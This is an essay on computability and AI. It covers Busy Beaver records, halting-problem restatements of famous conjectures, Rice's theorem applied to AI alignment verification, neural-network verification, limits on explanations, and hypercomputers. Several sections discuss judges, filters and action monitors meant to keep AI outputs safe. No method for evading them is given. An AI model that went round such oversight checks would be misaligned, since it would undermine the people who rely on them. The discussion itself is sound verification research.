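As Aaronson explains, ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(n), where n is the number of states in this machine. If ZF proved that S(n) is some number k, it could also prove that the machine is still running after k steps and so never halts.

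A careless construction of the machine would have millions of states. People now compete to make it smaller, and the table lists the main records from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

| States | Date | Who | Recorded use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None |
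| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | None |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira (a pseudonym) | ChatGPT for the machine, Claude for the formal proof |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT for the machine, GPT and Claude for the formal proof |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude for the formal proof |

The first machine differed slightly in that it depended on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. It also depended, as Aaronson recalled in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, on the consistency of a system stronger than ZF. The last three machines come with proofs in Rocq.

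ChatGPT helped people find smaller machines, and Claude helped them write proofs that a computer could check. The proofs mattered because Mira had been announcing machines found with GPT-6 Astra since 22 September, before any of them had a finished formal proof. Those machines started at 387 states and reached 256 by the end of September. The record had taken more than nine years to fall from 748 states to 432, and it then halved in ten days of October.

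This shows that ZF's limits appear with smaller machines than anyone had demonstrated before, though it doesn't change what ZF can prove. ZF can prove the value of S(5) but not that of S(215), so the first value it can't prove lies somewhere from S(6) to S(215). Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF can't prove the value of S(20). After the new six-state record in 2025, he wondered whether to lower that number to 7, 8 or 9.

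### The Riemann hypothesis as a halting question

Many famous problems can be restated as questions about whether a particular machine halts. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test these even numbers in order and halt at the first one that isn't such a sum, so it runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Because 25 states are enough for this machine, knowing S(25) would in principle settle the conjecture.

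The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. It has equivalent forms that a program can check one whole number at a time. An earlier machine based on the hypothesis had 744 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Joseph M. Shunia published a preprint on 23 September 2026 with a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false.

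Running that machine could never have shown that the hypothesis is true, because it might always have halted later. The answer came from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof as Lean code instead of a conventional paper. At 17 million lines, it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

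The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 175,187 modules, too many for anyone to check by reading. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled them all without an error and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The next day, after several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the statement it proves.

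The hypothesis is true, so Shunia's machine and the older 744-state machine both run forever, provided that they were built correctly. The halting problem is still undecidable, but these two machines were open cases before November and no longer are.

### One method for all machines, or many methods for many

Undecidability doesn't rule out a correct answer for any particular machine, because the answer is either "halts" or "never halts" and a trivial program can print either one. But an AI system that never gives a wrong answer about halting must give no answer for some machines, and the diagonal argument shows how to build one of these machines from the system's code. Another system could settle that machine, and so could the same system after learning something new from outside. The theorem doesn't limit how many machines people and AI can settle between them.

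The remaining six-state machines form a finite list, so the halting theorem doesn't rule out finding S(6). Blanchard and colleagues nonetheless predict, alluding to Brady's failed prediction about S(5), that nobody will ever prove its value. Their reasons are that Antihydra and similar machines look extremely hard, and that some undecided machine might halt after even more steps than the current record holder. These reasons for pessimism are sensible, but weaker now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. ZF might also be unable to settle whether one of these machines halts, though Dos Santos and colleagues call that speculative.

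If ZF cannot settle whether a machine halts, mathematicians can add axioms. ZF together with the axiom "ZF is consistent" immediately proves that the 215-state machine never halts. But the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a new machine searching for contradictions in it never halts. Much stronger theories have the same limit. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that runs forever, though this cannot be proved even in a theory that adds an axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

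Stronger axioms therefore settle more halting questions, but not all of them. Automating the choice of axioms doesn't help, because a program that keeps adding axioms by a fixed rule is still subject to the halting theorem. People or AI systems might instead choose axioms by judgement, using evidence from outside any fixed rule, but then they can choose a false one. If ZF is consistent, adding the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent" creates no contradiction, and the resulting theory wrongly proves that the 215-state machine halts.

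## Deciding in advance whether an AI program will ever do harm

Before releasing an AI system, developers would ideally run its code through a checking program that reliably tells them whether it will ever do anything catastrophic. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no checker can do this for every program. His theorem does not rule out guaranteeing the safety of a particular advanced system, although some writers on AI safety have concluded that it does. For the systems people actually build, the size of the calculation and the difficulty of defining harm are more serious obstacles than Rice's theorem.

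### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. What a program computes is the output, if any, that it gives for each input, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Produces a forbidden output for at least one input" is a property of what a program computes, because two programs that always give the same outputs either both have it or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that "has at most 100 states" is not such a property, and a checker can decide it by counting the states.

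To prove this for forbidden outputs, suppose that a checker C always determines correctly whether a program ever prints the word LAUNCH. For any program P and input x, we can write a program R that ignores its own input, runs P on x without showing P's output, and then prints LAUNCH. R reaches that last step only if P stops, so C could determine whether P stops on x by examining R's code. This would solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist.

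The same method works for any other non-trivial property. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property, and choose a program G that has it. R now runs P on x and then runs G on its own input. If P stops, R computes the same function as G and so has the property, but if P never stops, R loops forever on every input and so lacks it. If the looping program has the property, we can apply the same argument to the property's opposite.

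### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The paper assumes there is a judge function, a program that accepts or rejects a system's output for a given input. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can correctly determine for every system whether it is aligned. The paper also gives a diagonal argument, using a model that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

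But like the halting theorem, Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. A developer needs to check only one system and can design it to be easy to check. Melo and colleagues make this point and argue that developers should build systems from parts already proved to be aligned.

Some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless in ZF. If ZF is consistent, one example is the 215-state machine with an added instruction to print LAUNCH when it halts. But a developer would have little reason to put such a machine in a product.

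In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey more than 40 claimed limits and attribute them to deduction, induction, trade-offs, intractability, or the impossibility of telling apart systems that produce the same data. They list "unverifiability" as a consequence of Rice's theorem and conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. This conclusion is too strong if it refers to particular systems, because a proof about one system can guarantee the property it proves. The same objection applies to an older theorem about containing a superintelligence, which also follows from Rice's theorem.

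The survey marks another claim, that AI decisions are unexplainable, as not proven, because the argument for it treats an explanation as a mathematical proof. According to the survey, the proof that AI is uncontrollable holds only under degenerate conditions, and the same proof would apply to controlling other people or oneself.

### Programs that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose that developers build only systems that are certain to stop. A single pass through a neural network always stops, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, and an agent runs such a model in a loop, so both need a fixed limit on the number of steps. The judge can then examine each output before release and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. Every released output is therefore acceptable to the judge, even if the model is completely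 untrustworthy.

The paper also claims that guaranteed stopping makes alignment and other properties decidable, but the input must also have a maximum length. For example, a program could take a number n, run P on x for n steps, and print LAUNCH if P has stopped by then and OK if it hasn't. This program always stops, but it prints LAUNCH for some n if and only if P stops on x, so no checker can handle all programs of this kind. If every input has L bits, as in the paper's own example of a network, a checker can run the program on all 2ᴸ inputs. Real computers always limit input length, but there can still be far too many inputs to check. At 7 bits per character, there are 2⁷⁰⁰ possible 100-character prompts.

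Gumbau Mezquita objects that an advanced AI may modify itself, so a safety guarantee has to cover whatever finite system it becomes next. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that no checker can certify safety across all finite configurations. He also uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary system will still be safe after its next modification.

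These results are also about arbitrary systems. A system could reject every modification that lacks a proof that the new version is safe. It would miss some safe improvements because their safety is hard to prove, which could be a serious disadvantage if competitors were less careful. Gumbau Mezquita regards such designs as sacrifices, and accepts that a checker can in principle certify one fixed finite system at one moment.

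The judge is a weaker point in the proposal. It has to detect harmful outputs and, for an agent, harmful combinations of outputs that each look acceptable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that some language models accept harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. This limit comes from how much a filter can compute in a reasonable time, so it would remain even if every program stopped.

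### "Don't know" answers and programs with proofs

Rice's theorem also applies only to checkers that always give a definite answer. If a checker is allowed to answer "don't know", it is easy to write one that never approves an unsafe program. It has to give this answer for infinitely many safe programs. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table and have a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out. But the checker may still approve most of the programs people want to use.

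Programmers can also write a proof together with the program and have a proof assistant check it. Finding the proof is harder than checking it, especially for a program with loops, which may repeat any number of times. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. For a program that moves money between accounts, one invariant is that the total doesn't change. If programmers prove that a single pass keeps the total the same, then any number of passes will too.

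Language models are useful for suggesting invariants. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the model guesses an invariant and a formal tool checks it. A wrong guess wastes some time but cannot produce a false proof, as long as the tool is correct.

This works well for ordinary code, because its author usually has a reason for each line. But a neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training, so developers usually have to verify the network after training.

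### What it costs to verify a neural network

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we specify which units receive positive numbers, the network's calculation becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Checking every combination therefore always gives the right answer, but a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which can be far too many to check.

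Großmann cites a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for this verification would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

One set of test problems in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why verifying a neural network can be hard. Each problem turns a logical formula into a ReLU network with one input per variable, and each input can be any number from 0 to 1. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs make the formula true, and the second is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The first output can reach 1 while the second is not positive exactly when the formula can be true. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any such formula can be true.

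More complicated properties can be even harder to verify. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that the difficulty can rise each time a property switches between "for every" and "there is". *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that checking whether two simplified transformers are equivalent can take exponential memory. It also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers with unbounded numerical precision, which real models don't have.

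All these results concern the worst case, and practical tools often do much better. The best ones calculate upper and lower limits for each layer's values over a range of inputs. If the limits at the output exclude the forbidden result, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem, for example into one case where a unit is on and another where it is off, and tries again.

In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within time limits that were often a few minutes or less. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives some of the winner's results.

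| Network | Parameters | What the tool had to check | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box of inputs gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network follows rules about when to advise a turn | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 of 200 |
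| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all of the pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have only two or three layers, but the people who set the problems had removed the easy cases, and attention is harder to analyse than ReLU units. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose faulty verifiers, since it leaves out most images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

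This kind of verification is still far from feasible for large language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested its method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It certified attention patterns in the first two layers against tiny changes to the input, but for one size of change it succeeded in only about 48% of cases in the second layer. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that guarantees for large language models instead cover the filters around a model, its average behaviour on some range of prompts, or the actions a monitor can see.

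A yes-or-no guarantee may also be the wrong aim for a model that chooses its words at random. Such a model usually gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle produce any text unless something blocks the unlikely tokens. It is more useful to ask how likely a harmful output is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops a method for proving limits on this probability. The limits would have to be very low for a popular system, because a system that gives a billion answers a day would fail about once a day even if it failed only once in a billion answers.

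### Can people understand a model completely?

If developers can't verify a model, they might hope to understand it well enough to trust it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on explanations that are completely faithful, meaning that a computer could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output. Let Q be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y for a prompt x. Let C be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x, known as the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x. Apart from some small terms, the theorem is

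−log₂ Q + length of the explanation in bits ≥ C.

This is because the explanation can be used to compress the answer. Anyone who can calculate the model's probabilities can give short codes to likely answers, so y needs only about −log₂ Q bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct y, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. If the model is good, Q is high and the code is short, so the explanation must be long whenever the correct answers are complex.

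Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. This seems right for today's largest models, but the inequality supports it only weakly. An answer can be described by writing it out in full, so C is never much more than the answer's length. For a one-page answer, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out a completely faithful explanation of about a page. An explanation that covers every prompt must be at least about as long as the longest one needed for any single prompt, which is still a modest requirement.

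The theorem also doesn't show that a faithful explanation is uncomputable. The model's code and parameters are already a faithful explanation, though nobody could read them all. People don't need a complete explanation to rule out a particular harm. For example, they can prove that a filter blocks the word LAUNCH without knowing anything about the model whose output it filters.

### Defining harm

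Rice's theorem and the verification tools both start with a property that somebody has already defined. Defining "prints LAUNCH" is easy, but whether an output is harmful depends on what happens after it leaves the computer. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds. This may be harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on similar binding. The program and its outputs are the same before and after the pathogen appears, so harm in this sense is not a property of what the program computes, and neither Rice's theorem nor any other theorem about computability applies to it.

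One solution is to replace "harm" with rules about actions, such as "never send a payment without confirmation". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that monitors can enforce rules about the order of an agent's actions with a delay of milliseconds per rule. But turning ordinary-language requirements into formal rules is still an unsolved problem, and an agent can do harm in ways that no rule covers.

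Another option is to include a model of the world in the proof. The drone problems in the competition do this with a small neural network that approximates how the drone moves. The proofs are about that network, so they apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate. The sentence classifiers have a similar gap. They are meant to recognise, for example, when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. The tools check a box around the numerical codes of known wordings of the question, but a new wording may have a code outside the box. The tools also don't check the larger language model that produces the codes.

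People would still disagree about some harms even if they could predict every consequence, and their values change, partly because of AI. Großmann therefore argues that alignment has no fixed target and that nobody can solve it permanently. This matters less for the worst outcomes, since almost everyone agrees that starting a deadly epidemic is harmful. The main difficulty there is working out which outputs could lead to one. A hypercomputer that solved the halting problem could determine whether any given program ever prints LAUNCH, but somebody would still have to decide which outputs to forbid.

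## Whether the human brain computes something AI cannot

Writers on both sides of the dispute about human-level AI appeal to the Church–Turing thesis or related theorems. Some argue that AI can do whatever brains do, because brains are physical and a computer can simulate any physical system. Others argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that mathematicians can do something no computer can. Neither argument works as it stands. A third group accepts that a computer could run a model of the brain but thinks nobody will ever obtain such a model.

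### From physical brains to digital ones

The philosopher John Searle wrote that it follows "trivially" from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain. But the original thesis is about what a clerk can calculate by rote. It applies to the brain only if the brain works by following an effective method, which is the point in dispute. Jack Copeland named this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds what may be the earliest example in a 1951 paper by John von Neumann. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes finding another in an encyclopedia entry published under his own name.

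Turing's analysis of the clerk doesn't extend to the rest of mental life. He allowed the clerk only finitely many states of mind because a clerk who confused two states would make mistakes. That reason doesn't limit how many states a brain can have when it isn't calculating, and neuroscientists usually describe neurons with equations whose quantities vary continuously.

The modest physical version of the thesis doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only physical systems that compute. If the brain computes, it implies that a Turing machine can compute the same functions. But some physical systems, such as stomachs, don't compute, and Piccinini argues that only neuroscience can determine whether brains do.

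The argument from physics therefore needs the bold version, which covers every finite physical system. True randomness is one problem for that version, and Piccinini points out another, which is that a digital computer can only approximate quantities that vary continuously. How close the approximation must be depends on its purpose. A simulation would have to follow a particular person's brain extremely closely to predict what that person will say next Tuesday, but to do the person's job it would only have to behave as such a brain plausibly might, and it could use random numbers in place of random events. The bold version could therefore be strictly false without making much difference to AI.

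Whether a simulated brain would be conscious is a separate question. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort 14 objections to digital consciousness, only three of which concern what outputs a computer can produce from given inputs. They consider it an open question whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

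The best-known argument that they do comes from Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a machine produces exactly the arithmetical truths that some person can prove.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so its outputs are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, there is a sentence G, amounting to "F does not prove G", that F cannot prove and that is therefore true.
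4. The person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a correct model of the person.

Adding the Gödel sentence G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the new machine has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas offered the argument as a method for refuting any machine proposed as a model of the mind.

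The problem is in step 4, because the reasoning establishes only "if F is consistent, then G", which F can also prove if it is strong enough. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to capture the person's own mathematical reasoning, they must know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a person whose reasoning is F cannot prove this if F is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports that Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared.

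For example, mathematicians believe that the 215-state machine searching for a contradiction in ZF will run forever, because they trust that ZF is consistent. An AI system can draw the same conclusion from the same assumption, with the same risk of being wrong.

Lucas replied that people correct their contradictions when they notice them. He also pointed out that in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, yet people don't believe every statement. But a contradiction could be so hard to find that nobody has ever used it. Mathematicians can also be wrong for a long time. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody showed that it was faulty until Percy Heawood did so 11 years later.

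Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that people might be machines without being able to find out which ones. The system F could be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. The argument also fails for machines that contradict themselves, as language models sometimes do, because Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems.

The physicist Roger Penrose published a new version of the argument in 1994. Suppose that F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so F is sound. Adding the statement "I am F" to F gives a system F′, which must also be sound, so I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though F′ is supposed to include all the reasoning I just used. This contradiction means that F does not capture my reasoning.

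David Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound, and he argues that this claim itself leads to a contradiction. Penrose answered that ordinary mistakes don't count, because mathematicians can correct them, and that only the results they regard as "unassailable" have to be true. Drew McDermott found this too vague. It is hard to see how anyone could identify the unassailable results before finding out which ones survive.

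In 1951, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He believed the first alternative but didn't claim to have proved it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out precise assumptions about proof, truth and an idealised mind free of human limitations. Gödel's either-or statement is provable from these assumptions, but the first alternative is not. Since the assumptions seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose relied on, Koellner hopes this result will end the debate over their arguments. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, goes further and presents theorems implying that the arithmetic Lucas attributes to human minds is inconsistent.

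*Provability of Consistency* (2026), a newer reply, questions whether machines have the blind spot at all. It accepts that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, cannot prove the usual sentence expressing its consistency. But it argues that this sentence is stronger than consistency requires, and that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a different sense. Logicians may disagree about which sense matters, but the objection to step 4 holds either way.

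### Penrose's new physics

Penrose's argument led him to conclude that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. He thought these processes occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, where quantum effects might influence the connections between neurons. Known quantum effects would not be enough, because a quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, so Penrose also expects a revolution in physics.

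Penrose's critics in the 1990s attacked both the biology and the reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley Klein objected that quantum effects would be hard to find in the brain because it is so warm and its proteins are so floppy. Klein also noted that Penrose accepted that neurons fire classically, and that he had identified no change in their connections that required quantum mechanics. Tim Maudlin doubted that Penrose's claims about physics would follow even if his argument from Gödel were sound. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* likewise treats the quantum brain as a completely separate issue. Penrose offers some other reasons for thinking that classical physics can't explain consciousness, but without the Gödel argument there is little reason to think that the missing physics is uncomputable.

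If he were right, the bold version would be false and digital AI might lack some human ability. But engineers might then learn to build machines that use the same physics as brains.

There is also a simple reason to doubt that a person's behavior could ever be uncomputable. Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a human mind produces only a finite amount of output, which a programmer could store in a machine. Lucas replied that the question is what a person could do, not what the person happens to do. But a machine could also store a table covering what the person could do. There are finitely many possible typed conversations of up to a million characters, so a finite table could list, for each one, the probability of each possible next reply from the person, to any chosen accuracy. A Turing machine can use any finite table, so this works whether or not the brain contains uncomputable physics. The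 table would be too large to build, and nobody knows what to put in it, so the practical question is whether people can obtain a program that does the same job.

### Landgrebe and Smith on models nobody can obtain

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) do not think the human brain computes something AI cannot. They are materialists, and they argue that nobody can ever know the brain's equations and starting state, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody did. An exact simulation would need the starting quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the environment, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible course of events, so it wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment.

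They argue more generally that brains and their surroundings are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if its average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories at a single moment. In a non-ergodic process these averages can differ, so data about a group can be misleading about any one member.

They illustrate this with a wager from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player flips a fair coin. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their original wealth. Over a long game, heads and tails roughly balance, so a typical player loses about 5% of their wealth a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

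After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting wealth. Three players in four have lost money, although the average is up by about 10%. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,000 because a few have won enormous amounts, but the median player has about 52 cents.

Developers train a machine-learning model on some examples and estimate its future error by testing it on others. The estimate is reliable only if future cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in a non-ergodic world future cases will always come from a different distribution, so a good test score guarantees nothing about later performance.

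### What the argument leaves standing

Non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process hard to model. Two lines of arithmetic describe the wager completely, including what happens to the typical player. A simpler example is a coin that is tossed once, with the result written down over and over. Each record contains only heads or only tails, while the average over many records is half of each, so the process is non-ergodic. But anyone who has seen the first entry can predict all the others. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the wager doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. Their case therefore depends on the claim that these patterns are missing, which seems too strong. Language, faces and traffic all come from complex systems, and all have patterns that people and machines learn.

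Imitating a skill doesn't require simulating a brain particle by particle. A pocket calculator multiplies without any model of a mathematician's neurons. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models such as language models are computable, but they argue that intelligence needs the whole system, because drugs or disease that affect part of the brain can badly impair intelligence. This is evidence that a brain needs its own parts, but a machine that works differently may not need them. They also say that brains respond well to non-ergodic surroundings without any preparation. If so, a physical system can cope with such surroundings without a complete mathematical model of them, and evolution produced that system without using such a model.

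Landgrebe and Smith have stronger evidence for their criticism of benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which strongly suggests that the models had seen those solutions in training. When a newer test designed to avoid this was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith note that the newer tasks are also harder, and they accept that bad benchmarks don't prove that a capability is missing.

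Contamination can't explain computer-checked proofs of previously unsolved problems. The training data could not have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one until Alpöge found it with Claude. Alpöge released the proof six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's essay, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. A proof checker also avoids a problem that Landgrebe and Smith raise, which is that a fluent style can sway human and AI judges. These results count directly against their prediction that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material.

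They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, whereas their main claim is about open-ended environments. That distinction is reasonable, but AI systems have also begun to rival strong human forecasters in contests to predict future events. They complain of high error rates in software engineering, but concede that language models are very effective there when people review the output carefully.

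Their point about guarantees still holds. Suppose a model has learned the wager from a million rounds and the organiser then changes the losing factor from 0.6 to 0.5. The old data could not have revealed the change, and the model's excellent test score doesn't measure how well it will do under the new rule. It might adapt after a few rounds or keep applying the old rule. A developer who wants a guarantee has to assume some limit on how much conditions can change, or prove a property that holds for every possible input. People have no such guarantee about their own judgement in new conditions either, so its absence doesn't show that machines can't match them.

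## Machines proposed to compute the uncomputable

Even if the brain can compute only what a Turing machine can, some other physical system might compute more. Physicists and logicians have proposed two main kinds of hypercomputer. One would use curved spacetime to let an observer get the result of an endless computation after a finite wait, and the other would use quantities that are exact to infinitely many digits. Nobody has built either kind, and both seem to need something that real matter can't provide.

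### Endless time inside a finite wait

A computer could settle whether a program halts by running it forever and sending a signal if it stopped, but nobody can wait forever. According to relativity, however, gravity slows time, so a clock at the top of a tower runs slightly faster than one at the bottom. The effect is much stronger near a black hole. Németi and Dávid (2006), in *Relativistic Computers and the Turing Barrier*, describe a programmer who spends a few days very close to a black hole while a computer farther away works for a few million years.

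A finite speedup isn't enough to decide halting, because a program that has run for a few million years may still stop later. Spacetimes that would allow an infinite speedup are called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth. They contain a worldline (an object's path through space and time) along which a clock would tick forever, yet which lies entirely in the past of a single event E. This means that a signal travelling no faster than light could reach E from any point on the worldline. If a computer follows that worldline and an observer reaches E after a finite time, the observer can receive a message sent at any point in the computer's infinite run.

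Neither the flat spacetime of special relativity nor a black hole that doesn't rotate has this property. Andréka, Madarász and colleagues explain in *Relativistic computation* (2017) that a programmer who hovered just outside such a black hole for long enough would be crushed, while one who fell in would miss the computer's later signals. A rotating black hole has a second horizon inside the first, where a repelling effect from the rotation overcomes gravity. István Németi's group in Budapest based its design on this inner horizon.

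Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, give a version that decides whether any program P halts.

1. The programmer and the computer start together outside a large, slowly rotating black hole and agree on a coded signal.
2. The computer stays in a circular orbit and runs P. It sends the signal if P stops, and otherwise sends nothing.
3. The programmer falls through the outer horizon towards the inner one, on a path that lets every signal the computer could ever send arrive before the programmer reaches the inner horizon.
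4. If the signal arrives, P halts. If the programmer crosses the inner horizon without receiving it, P never halts.

If P were the 215-state machine that searches ZF for a contradiction, the programmer would learn whether ZF is consistent. Etesi and Németi cite classical calculations suggesting that the programmer could survive the fall, because the singularity is a ring that a falling body can avoid and the stretching forces at the inner horizon of a sufficiently large black hole are negligible.

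### Objections to the black-hole computer

One problem is that the programmer receives all of the computer's future signals in a finite time, so later signals arrive closer together and with more energy, as does light from everything else outside the black hole. Wüthrich (2014) warns in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation* that this radiation would kill the programmer unless its sources faded quickly enough. Andréka and colleagues propose a shield that lets through only the agreed signal, or a courier who follows the programmer in with a written message.

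The computer also has to work forever, which requires unlimited memory and energy. Piccinini objected that any machine running for an infinite time is certain to make an error. That is true if the yearly risk of error is constant, but not necessarily if the risk falls. If it is 1% in the first year and halves each year after, the total risk stays below 2%. Andréka and colleagues suggest achieving something like this with a fleet of self-reproducing robots that correct one another's errors.

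Every Malament–Hogarth spacetime also violates a strong form of determinism, because the state of all of space at one moment does not determine everything that happens later. Some physicists think such violations are physically impossible. Andréka and colleagues reply that physicists don't generally treat this kind of determinism as a requirement for a realistic spacetime.

Etesi and Németi claim only that their design is consistent with classical general relativity, which leaves out quantum effects. They accept that these effects could stop it from working. A very late signal would be so short that detecting it might require a clock more accurate than physics allows, and the black hole might evaporate before the computer sent it.

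### A quantum limit on the speedup

Leron Borsten and Hyungrok Kim took up these quantum effects in April 2026, in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*. They define the speedup α as the computer's running time divided by the time τ that passes for the observer. For flat spacetime, they prove that

ln α ≤ πTτ,

where T is the highest temperature the observer can survive. The formula uses natural units, in which the speed of light and the constants that convert between temperature, energy and frequency all equal 1.

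In flat spacetime an observer can gain time only by accelerating, as in the twin paradox, where the twin who turns round and comes back has aged less. The best strategy is for the observer to keep a constant acceleration a while the computer coasts. This gives

α = 2 sinh(aτ/2) / (aτ),

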